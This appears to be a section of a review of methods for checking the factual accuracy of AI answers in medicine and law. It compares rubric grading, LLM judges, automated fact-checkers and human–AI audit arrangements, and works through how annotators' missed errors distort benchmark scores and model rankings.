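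Against the final labels, the two physicians have balanced F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader's. Every grader's score is higher than the balanced F1 between the two physicians, but those figures aren't comparable because the graders are scored against the final labels.

That comparison is unfair in the other direction, since the physicians' own verdicts helped determine the labels. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both judged. If the group kept the verdicts they agreed on and sided with one physician in each dispute, the two would match the final labels 87.8% of the time on average, however accurate they were. Their published scores average 0.878. A fair test would need a third physician who had no part in making the labels.

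Hisada and colleagues also ran a smaller check that avoids this problem. They compared English-language graders with individual physicians' verdicts on 52 conversations from HealthBench's public data. The graders reached a balanced F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. This suggests the graders agree with physicians somewhat less than physicians agree with each other, but the evidence is weak because there were only 852 physician labels.

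*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with far more data, gives every case 30 criteria of equal weight. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, each applied the criteria to answers from 11 models on 250 cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. Balanced F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers. As a grader, GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against the larger group and 0.738 against the smaller.

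On that measure, GPT-5.1 is about as good as another group of physicians, but when it disagrees with physicians it is usually stricter. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. These figures imply that, of every 100 criteria, GPT-5.1 rejected about 18 that the larger group had marked as met and accepted only about 4 that the group had rejected. A developer who replaced the physicians with GPT-5.1 would therefore see lower scores.

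Rankings change less. When Zheng and colleagues regraded the full benchmark with a more lenient judge, four of the top five models stayed in the top five. Researchers can also estimate and correct a bias like this if physicians grade some of the same answers, as a later section explains.

### Does agreement show accuracy?

If a model agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other, it is as accurate as an expert, provided that all the graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose two physicians each give the right verdict 85% of the time. They are both right on 72.25% of criteria (0.85 × 0.85) and both wrong on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so they agree on 74.5%. If a model also makes independent mistakes and agrees with each physician 74.5% of the time, its accuracy must be 85% too.

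The argument fails if the mistakes overlap. With only two possible verdicts, graders disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and a mistake that they share counts as agreement. Therefore:

error rate of A + error rate of B = rate of disagreement + 2 × rate of shared errors

The next table keeps the physician's accuracy at 85% and the agreement at 74.5%, and varies only how often the model and the physician are both wrong.

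| Both wrong | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5% |
| 2.25% (independent mistakes) | 85% |
| 7.5% | 74.5% |
| 15% (the model repeats all the physician's mistakes) | 59.5% |

A model can reach the same level of agreement with a physician whether it is better than the physician or not much better than a coin toss. Narrowing this range requires evidence about the errors they share, or verdicts whose truth is known in some other way. Measuring agreement more precisely does not narrow it.

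Faulty criteria are one source of shared errors, because a physician and a model that both apply them faithfully will agree on the wrong score. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for telling a user what to do while waiting for an ambulance, which is good advice. Another rubric gave seven points for suggesting that a breastfeeding mother split or skip doses of her antidepressant, and deducted ten for recommending such a change without advising her to consult her psychiatrist.

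A sound criterion can also become wrong in another country. In one HealthBench conversation, a user in Brazil has acute chest pain, and the rubric requires the Brazilian emergency numbers. When the rubric was only translated into Japanese, none of 54 chatbot answers met that criterion, and any careful grader would have failed them all on it. After physicians replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the answers met it.

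Training a grader on physicians' verdicts could make it share more of their errors. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its balanced F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.844 against the larger group of physicians and from 0.771 to 0.808 against the smaller. After training, it agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. Some of the gain may come from understanding the criteria better, and some from copying the physicians' habits, including bad ones. The test answers came from models absent from the training data but apparently concerned the same 250 cases, so the grader may do worse on new questions.

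A model can also disagree with annotators because it finds errors they missed. This explained most of GPT-5's disagreement with the first-pass annotators in the Cecil and Freedman study. A developer who chose the judge that best matched those annotators would have chosen one that flagged almost no errors.

### Rubrics for legal answers

Legal benchmarks provide much less evidence about whether a model can replace a second expert. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* describes two earlier benchmarks. LEXam includes open-ended questions from law exams, and GreekBarBench provides human experts' scores for AI answers to bar-exam-style questions.

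In the Japanese study, seven members of a law faculty marked all 189 answers to 21 essay questions, with one expert for each subject. They gave each answer an overall mark out of 100, based on how well it identified the issues, analysed the law and applied it to the facts. The average mark was 25.6. In the real exam, a candidate who scores below 25 fails outright.

Only one expert marked each answer, so there is no measure of how closely experts agree to compare a model against. It is also impossible to tell whether differences between subjects come from their difficulty or from harsher marking. For example, either could explain why OpenAI's o3, without example answers in the prompt, averaged 51.3 in constitutional law and 10.7 in civil law.

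The study is more informative about what an overall mark leaves out. The law graduate checked the references separately, and the table shows the results for the 21 answers each model wrote without examples.

| Model | Average mark | False references per answer | Share of references that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 11.2 | 34.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 0.6 | 11.7% |

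o3 earned the highest marks and cited the most false law. Part of the reason is that it cited far more law than the others, which may also have helped its marks. High marks and false references don't always go together. Claude 3 Opus did best of all when the prompt included sample answers and the relevant statutes, with an average mark of 37.1 and only 5.1% false references. But a reader who had only the marks would not know that o3's answers contained about 11 false references each.

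Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, try to make the rubric cover such errors. For each of 3,414 questions on Chinese law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a checklist from a verified answer, and legal experts corrected it. Each item names a type of error, such as a non-existent statute, a wrong deadline or a missed exception. An LLM judge then applied the checklist to everything an AI agent did, including its searches. The judge found at least one error in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent.

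Those rates are high partly because Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice or similar question only if six other models had failed it on every attempt. The open-ended questions, about 45% of the set, did not have to pass this test. The measure is also very sensitive to false alarms, since one flag is enough to count a run as faulty. If a judge had an independent 4% chance of wrongly flagging each item on a 20-item checklist, it would find an error in 56% of perfect runs. The average number of error types per run is more informative.

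### Errors that no criterion mentions

The haemophilia rubric gives eight points for "specific dosing" of clotting factor but does not state the right dose. Read literally, it would give all eight points to an answer that recommended ten times too much, and a grader who applied every criterion correctly could still give that answer full marks.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They took answers written by o3 and had another model, without access to the rubric, add one medical error to each, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study, and leave the rest unchanged. Doctors and other clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A grader then scored both versions with the benchmark's criteria.

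On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the original and the faulty version most often tied. Farrow and colleagues score each benchmark by adding the share of pairs in which the original scored higher to half the share of ties. A perfect rubric would score 1, and one that ignored the errors would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, which means the share of pairs won by the original was about 20 percentage points higher than the share won by the faulty version. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' chats, scored little better than chance, perhaps because its questions have about two criteria each, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample.

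The original answer scored higher on the rubric in most pairs for only three of 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors detected least often, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. Rubrics miss these errors because a physician writing one can predict that an answer might fail to tell someone to go to hospital, but can't list every wrong number that a chatbot might write.

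A better grader does not solve this. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result. More specific criteria help if they happen to include the fact that the error changes. In a separate test of 490 pairs of correct and false answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

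Another remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. In one test, this caught 91% of invented evidence, but the researchers had told the grader exactly which kind of error to look for. The grader also labeled real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. Developers increasingly use rubric scores to train models as well as to test them, so training doesn't discourage errors that don't lower the score.

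### Adding a claim-level check

An automated fact-checker examines every claim in the answer, so nobody has to predict the error. Farrow and colleagues applied a simplified version of SAFE, the search-based fact-checker described earlier, to 380 HealthBench pairs on which the rubric scores were tied. It extracted the added error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found no support for the claim in 87.5% of those. Overall, it caught about 78% of these errors, which made no difference to the rubric score, and did particularly well on wrong doses and invented evidence.

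It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, which nobody had verified, so some of these flags may be right. Others probably mark true claims for which the search found no support, as happened with medical libraries. Someone has to read the flagged claims before they count against an answer. The result also comes from planted errors, which may be easier to catch than natural ones. The pipeline in the Johns Hopkins study found only about a quarter of the double-checked errors that chatbots made on their own.

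A claim-level check has the opposite weakness to a rubric, because it misses omissions. The haemophilia answer leaves out that the clinician should call for help, but it still gets a perfect factuality score if every sentence in it is true. Farrow and colleagues left omissions out of their SAFE test. A rubric can catch an omission if an expert has listed the missing point. It can also penalise a chatbot for failing to ask a necessary question or for using language that the patient won't understand.

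In one ClinConsensus case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy may have developed lung inflammation as a side effect. All 11 models left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the reaction. A fact-checker could have passed every claim in their answers without detecting these omissions.

A rubric can also require too much. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 cases and other physicians grade them. On average, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians presumably left out things they considered unnecessary or had no time to write. An unmet criterion may therefore mean only that an answer is short. In a benchmark like ClinConsensus, where all criteria count equally, leaving out an emergency warning lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. HealthBench's points are meant to distinguish serious omissions from minor ones.

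## Who should check what, and in what order?

Software finds more errors in medical answers than first-pass annotators do, but it also raises false alarms and misses errors that people catch, so many projects use both. The order in which people and software work, and what each is given, determine which errors nobody examines.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 false claims. A reader working alone finds 20 and a tool finds 70, close to the rates in MDHJudgments. Suppose also that the reader is equally likely to notice an error whether or not the tool found it. The reader then finds 14 of the 70 errors the tool found and 6 of the 30 it missed. Together they find 76 and miss 24.

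There are four common ways to combine them:

- *Flag review.* The tool checks everything, and people look only at what it flags. They can remove false alarms, but the 30 errors that the tool passed survive, along with any real error that a reviewer wrongly clears.
- *Separate search.* People and the tool each check everything without seeing the other's marks, and an adjudicator settles the differences, as in MDHJudgments. At least 24 errors survive.
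- *Audit.* People see the tool's verdict on a claim and its reasons, then decide whether to accept them. If they judged the claims themselves beforehand, the same 24 errors survive, plus any that the tool's reasons talk them out of.
- *Judge with search.* An LLM judge looks things up and nobody reviews its verdicts. Whatever it misses survives, and its false alarms stay in the results.

In this example, separate search finds only six more errors than the tool alone, and a person has to read every claim to find them. The gain depends heavily on the assumption that the reader and the tool find errors independently. If the reader notices only errors that the tool also finds, the total stays at 70, but if the two never find the same error, it rises to 90. Organisers can measure the overlap on a small sample before they pay for a second full reading.

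A careless adjudicator can also cancel the gain. The reader and the tool disagree about 62 of the 76 errors. An adjudicator who wrongly dismisses one in ten of those loses about six, which brings the total back to 70.

### Sending people the uncertain claims

A tool can also send people the claims it is unsure about, whether or not it judges them false. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their tool searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict. Paid online raters, not selected for fact-checking skill, judged the same sentences.

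The tool was right on 87.7% of sentences and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the tool's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right more often, 71.3% against 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the tool's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the evidence the tool had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

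People had to review only 15% of the sentences, but as with flag review, they never see some of the tool's errors. The published figures imply that the tool was wrong about 236 sentences and that roughly 125 of those wrong verdicts were confident enough to skip human review. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

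### Experts auditing an agent

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested auditing with experts on deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI agent compiles from many sources. PhD students in five fields, including public health and environmental engineering, wrote questions about subjects they had published on, and AI systems wrote reports in response. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 claims per report, each a whole sentence, as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

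The test set of 621 claims included 143 known-answer items. For 120 of these, the researchers took a sentence from a report and added an error. In one, they swapped the papers credited with two findings. In another, they changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one in every 300". The other 23 items were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The students knew that the set contained hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

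The students working alone judged only 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly. Three audit rounds followed, each with a stronger agent. When the agent disagreed with the current label, the expert compared its reasons with the existing ones and decided whether to change the label. The experts did not know how good the agents were, and were told in their instructions that both agents and people made mistakes.

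| Round | Agent audited | Accuracy on known-answer items | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about a third of the experts' time. These shares imply that auditing a claim in round 1 took a little over half as long as a first judgment, and auditing one in the later rounds took about 30% as long. Huang and colleagues also estimated that final accuracy would be 89.5% if experts audited three quarters of the disputes in each round, and 85.3% if they audited half.

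The researchers also report how verdicts changed, in percentages that match round 1. Converted to numbers of items, they are:

| Expert alone | Agent | Items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

When the experts were wrong and the agent was right, they accepted its correction 80% of the time (32 of 40). When they were right and the agent was wrong, they switched to its verdict 17% of the time (4 of 23), though with so few cases the true rate of these mistaken switches could plausibly be from 7% to 37%. Even so, the audited verdicts were right on 115 items, compared with 87 for the experts alone and 104 for the agent alone.

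At these rates, an audit in the earlier example would find about 64 of the 100 errors, six fewer than the tool found on its own. The experts would reject about 11 of the tool's 56 new finds and drop one of their own because the tool did not flag it. Auditing would still help by removing false alarms, but it would not necessarily find more errors. *DeepFact*'s experts improved on the agent because they were right about many items it got wrong. A reader who finds only 20% of errors can seldom correct a tool in this way.

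### What caused the improvement?

Most of the known-answer items were false, so someone who answered "unsupported" every time would score about 84%, well above the experts working alone and slightly above their score after the first audit. Experts would therefore have improved just by becoming more suspicious, so we can't tell from the rise in accuracy from 60.8% to 90.9% how much their judgment improved. Only 27% of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported, so the same suspicion would have done more harm there.

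The experts also returned to the same claims up to three times, so they may have improved because they had more time, knew the reports better or had practised. Measuring this would require a control group of experts who looked again without an agent, and Huang and colleagues describe none. None of the 16 items that both the expert and the agent got wrong improved in round 1, but this is weak evidence that a second look alone achieves little, because the experts had no disagreement to settle on those items and may not have reread them.

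The results may not transfer directly to medical or legal practice. Checking a research report means finding and comparing papers, while a doctor or lawyer must also decide whether the advice fits a particular person. Planted errors may also be easier to find than an AI system's own mistakes. The study shows that experts can tell many good corrections from bad ones, but it doesn't show how much of the 30-point gain came from the agents.

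### Giving a judge search tools

DeepFact-Eval, the agent in the last two rounds, works with whole documents, unlike the Johns Hopkins pipeline. It reads the full report for context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if there still isn't enough evidence.

With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 55.9% for SAFE, which judges claims from short search extracts. They differed mainly on supported claims, of which DeepFact-Eval accepted 88% and SAFE only 41%. Calling every claim supported would score about 59%, which is higher than SAFE's score. The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, though, because the experts had revised the reference labels after reading its arguments.

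When Huang and colleagues had agents audit each other, a weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They concluded that the evidence available to an auditor matters more than its skill at settling disputes. If that also holds for people, a better search may help more than a more senior adjudicator.

Search doesn't always add much to a good prompt. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. They generated pairs of long factual answers with GPT-4o mini, added errors to one answer in each pair, and asked the judges to choose the better one, so guessing would be right half the time.

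| GPT-4o judge | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

With the detailed prompt, the judge had to write its own answer first for comparison. That alone added 15 points, and search added only two more. When non-expert human annotators didn't declare a tie, they chose correctly 77% of the time.

These judges are old, and a judge can choose the better of two answers without finding every error in either. Search probably matters more when a claim depends on a particular document, as in the Princeton test of legal citations, where GPT-5 found far more errors with tools than without. Without search, a model may correctly identify a drug as unsafe in pregnancy, but it is much less likely to report correctly what is on page 46 of a decision.

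### When a wrong explanation persuades

Reading a tool's explanation can correct a reviewer's mistake or cause a new one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a retrieval system running on Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

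Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the benefit and the harm both depended on how the citations looked to them:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

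When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the citation may not have caused every change of mind, since a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in its sources. Still, the result suggests that asking reviewers to check citations is not enough to protect them from wrong answers. Lawyers may have the same problem, because legal answers usually cite authorities, but none of these experiments tested them.

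AI advice can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

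Participants in both studies recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. This may reduce over-reliance, as earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found, but does not eliminate it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. In both cases, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The review also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

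Hiding the tool's verdict from raters may work better. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on sentences where their tool had low confidence. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the tool was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the tool's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the tool was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though the display warned them that the information could mislead.

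The researchers also tried showing arguments for opposite verdicts. This avoided the harm but didn't help when the tool was right. In a later experiment with more practised raters, showing evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced it. Doctors and lawyers might respond more like the practised raters, so organisers need to test any display on the people who will use it.

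Other experiments favour evidence over explanations, though evidence has some drawbacks. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a PDF. An LLM's explanation made them accept more answers than the PDF alone did, while retrieved passages made them accept fewer, with some tendency to reject too many. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

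In a cautious audit, reviewers would therefore give their own judgment first, then see the sources, and then the tool's verdict. This takes longer, and reviewers may reject more of the tool's good corrections if they see its reasoning late or not at all.

### Which claims suit which checker?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared kinds of error in a census of three AI scribes, products that write a clinical note from a consultation. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations, most of them in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to review.

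Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each candidate against the note and the transcript, and were told to reject it if they could justify doing so. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31% of the notes had at least one. The table shows some of the categories.

| Suspected error | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
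| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Dose errors are good candidates for automated checking, at least when a transcript or another reliable record is available, because a reviewer can settle a dispute by comparing two numbers. Omissions are much less suitable because the reviewer has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

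The percentages show how many suspected errors strict AI reviewers confirmed, not how many were real. When Fox and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a lenient instruction, its confirmation rate on the same 1,295 suspected errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The order of the categories stayed broadly similar, but Claude confirmed 89% of the suspected cases of misplaced text, compared with only 4% for the full panel. Before comparing how well people and software find errors, organisers need to tell reviewers how serious an error must be to count.

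Two clinicians between them examined 46 flagged candidates from the census without knowing the panel's verdicts, and judged 45 to be genuine errors, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean nearly all the flags were real, or that clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to confirm. Organisers of a flag review could distinguish between these explanations by including some flags on claims known to be correct.

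A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), directly tested how well LLM judges detect omissions. The researchers removed a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the original. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved rates of 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

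Changing the wording of the prompt or taking several votes didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped, but the best version in one comparison still detected only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. People may be more consistent across error types, since the paper cites an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

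No transcript lists what a chatbot's answer should contain, so an expert has to write that list, as in a rubric. The next table shows a division of work that fits this evidence and the earlier results on legal citations. None of the studies tested the whole division.

| Question | First check | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is a dose, quotation or case reference accurate? | A tool compares it with a named source | Items that the tool cannot find or resolve |
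| Does a cited source support the statement? | A person and a model each read the source | Cases where they disagree |
| Does the advice or rule fit this patient or client? | A doctor or lawyer, with sources from a search tool | Every consequential claim |
| What has the answer left out? | An expert lists the essential points and a model looks for them | Points that seem to be missing |

### Time and cost

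*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows how much time software can save and what it can miss. Three pharmacists checked GPT-4o's answer to a woman who thought she might be pregnant and had taken isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus.

An automated check is not always faster than a person. The pharmacists took 18 minutes on average to check 16 claims, including searching for sources. GPT-4o checked its own answer in 42 seconds, but OpenBioLLM-70B took more than 33 minutes. The researchers ran OpenBioLLM-70B on a single rented processor, which explains its slowness more than the model itself does.

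The models identified 13 claims, and both judged all of them true. The pharmacists objected that the answer understated the importance of folic acid and was inconsistent about when to stop the drug. One part told the woman to stop after a positive test, while the conclusion told her to stop immediately, which is what the pharmacists advised. A separate GPT-4o check for contradictions missed this. The pharmacists considered none of the answer's claims outright false, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well either model finds false claims. On 20 short claims about medicines, half of them false, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B on 19.

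The pharmacists averaged just over a minute per claim. At the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid doctors, checking the 16 claims would cost about $39. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $19 for 16 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut its cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. The Johns Hopkins pipeline cost about half a cent per claim but missed most errors.

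When an automated check is cheap, most of the money goes to reviewing what it flags. Reviewing everything the Johns Hopkins pipeline flagged under its widest rule would take about 56 hours at the pharmacists' pace and cost roughly $7,300 at the doctors' rate of pay, compared with $150 for the automated check.

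## How does annotation error change a benchmark score?

As the first section showed, errors that annotators miss raise a chatbot's score and lower an error detector's. Either effect can be large enough that the wrong system ranks first.

### The answering model's error rate

Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its claims wrong, and an annotator reads 1,000 of them. With a recall of 21%, about the figure for first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments, the annotator finds 42 of the 200 errors. With a specificity of 99%, the annotator also flags 8 of the 800 correct claims. The benchmark reports 50 errors, or 5%. In general:

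measured error rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts real errors the annotator found, and the second counts correct claims the annotator flagged by mistake. In this example, 84% of the flags are right, which is close to the 87% that Cecil and Freedman measured, so the assumed specificity is realistic. The table applies the same annotator to chatbots of different quality.

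| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 9.0% |

When the true error rate rises by ten percentage points, the measured error rate rises by only two. If a developer halved a chatbot's true error rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 3%. With 500 claims per version, that fall would not be statistically significant, although a correctly measured fall of ten points clearly would be.

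When the chatbot's true error rate is below about 1.25%, false flags outnumber missed errors, so the chatbot looks slightly worse than it is. Specificity therefore matters more as chatbots improve.

The judge's error rate also varies with the claims. In *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues tested their AI judge on about 300 claims from answers about politics. Their published averages imply that the judge flagged roughly 27% of the claims that experts considered supported. At that rate, a chatbot that never made a mistake would appear to get 27% of its claims wrong. But when the judge graded four chatbots from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it flagged 0.9% to 4.3% of their claims. The test claims were presumably much harder than ordinary ones. Recall and specificity measured on one set of claims can therefore give nonsensical results when used in the formula for another set.

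How much annotation error distorts a score also depends on whether the benchmark grades sections or whole answers. If an answer has eight sections, each with an independent 20% chance of containing an error, about 83% of answers contain at least one error. An annotator who flags 5% of sections would flag something in about 34% of answers. This understates the error rate by a factor of 4 when sections are graded, but by a factor of about 2.5 when whole answers are graded.

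In MDHJudgments, the error rate depends heavily on which sections and verdicts are counted. It was 0.4% on the 1,339 sections where all first-pass annotators agreed, and about 10% according to individual annotators' verdicts. Across the 2,161 sections with claims, counting the adjudicators' verdicts on disputed sections raises the rate to about 28% with the fact-checkers and 32% with the doctors. These last two figures may be too high, because the adjudicators used a wider definition of error and knew that somebody had criticised the text. None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers had asked for a deliberate error in 140 of the 541 answers.

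### When the worse model wins

If annotators missed the same share of every model's errors, all the measured error rates would be too low, but the models' ranking would stay the same. Cecil and Freedman say that incomplete benchmarks can still "support comparisons across systems". That is true only if the annotators' recall is similar for each system.

Suppose model A makes obvious errors and model B makes subtle ones. To keep the sums simple, the annotators never flag a correct claim.

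| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Annotators' recall | 60% | 25% |
| Measured error rate | 6% | 5% |

Model B makes twice as many errors as Model A and still ranks first. This happens whenever the annotators' recall for B is less than half their recall for A. A larger benchmark would make the wrong ranking look more reliable, because with 10,000 claims per model, the one-point difference in B's favor would be statistically significant.

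Recall could plausibly differ between models in this way, because a model that writes more fluently may also make errors that are harder to notice. The whole-answer ratings in *CQA-EVAL* suggest that length can have a similar effect. But none of the studies discussed here measures annotators' recall separately for each answering model. MDHJudgments can't settle the question either, because GPT-4.1, the strongest of its three chatbots, wrote only the answers with deliberate errors.

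Recall also depends on the annotator. In MDHJudgments it was 37% for AI researchers and 12% for medical experts, though the two groups read different sections, so the real gap may be smaller. If each group graded a different chatbot, and both chatbots had a true error rate of 20%, the researchers would find errors in 7.4% of claims and the medical experts in 2.4%. Organisers can avoid this problem by assigning answers to annotators at random, but that doesn't help if one model's errors are harder to see.

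### The detector's score

Errors that annotators miss affect the score differently when the benchmark evaluates an error detector. Suppose 1,000 sections contain 200 errors, and a detector has 80% recall and 90% precision. It raises 178 flags, of which 160 are correct, but the reference labels contain only 42 of the 200 errors.

If the annotators and the detector miss errors independently, the detector finds 80% of the 42 labelled errors, or about 34, so its measured recall is still 80%. But its other 144 flags count as false alarms, even though 126 of them mark real errors, so its measured precision is 34/178, or about 19%.

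If the misses are independent and the labels contain no false errors, measured precision is true precision multiplied by the annotators' recall (0.90 × 0.21). A perfect detector that flagged all 200 errors and nothing else would have a measured precision of 21%.

In practice, some errors are probably hard for both the annotators and the detector to find. In the next table, the detector's true recall stays at 80% and its true precision at 90%, and only the number of the 42 labelled errors that it finds changes.

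| Overlap | Labelled errors found | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators missed everything that the detector missed | 42 | 100% | 24% |
| Independent misses | 34 | 80% | 19% |
| As little overlap as possible | 2 | 5% | 1% |

In the first row, the detector's recall looks perfect because the 40 errors it missed are also absent from the labels. Its precision improves only a little, because the labels still leave out most of the errors it found. In the last row, the detector finds almost all the errors that the annotators overlooked but almost none of the ones they noticed, so it looks useless when scored against their labels.

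A detector that copied the annotators, flagging only the 42 labelled errors, would score 100% on both measures while missing 158 unlabelled errors.

### One set of verdicts, three sets of labels

Cecil and Freedman scored the same GPT-5 verdicts against three sets of reference labels:

| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first-pass verdicts | 1,339 | 2% | 83% | 4% |
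| The same, plus doctors' adjudication | 1,730 | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' adjudication | 1,688 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

A precision of 2% means that GPT-5 flagged roughly 250 of the 1,339 sections, only five of which were labelled as containing an error. Because there were only six labelled errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% recall is 43% to 100%.

GPT-5's precision rises from 2% to 90% for two reasons. The first row leaves out all 402 sections on which the annotators disagreed, and these include nearly every section that any annotator had flagged. The published counts imply that GPT-5 had flagged 203 of the 402. If the organisers had kept all 402 and counted a single annotator's flag as an error, without adjudication, GPT-5's precision would have been about 46% and its recall 51%. The rest of the rise came from adjudicators, who upheld most of the errors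 that only GPT-5 had found.

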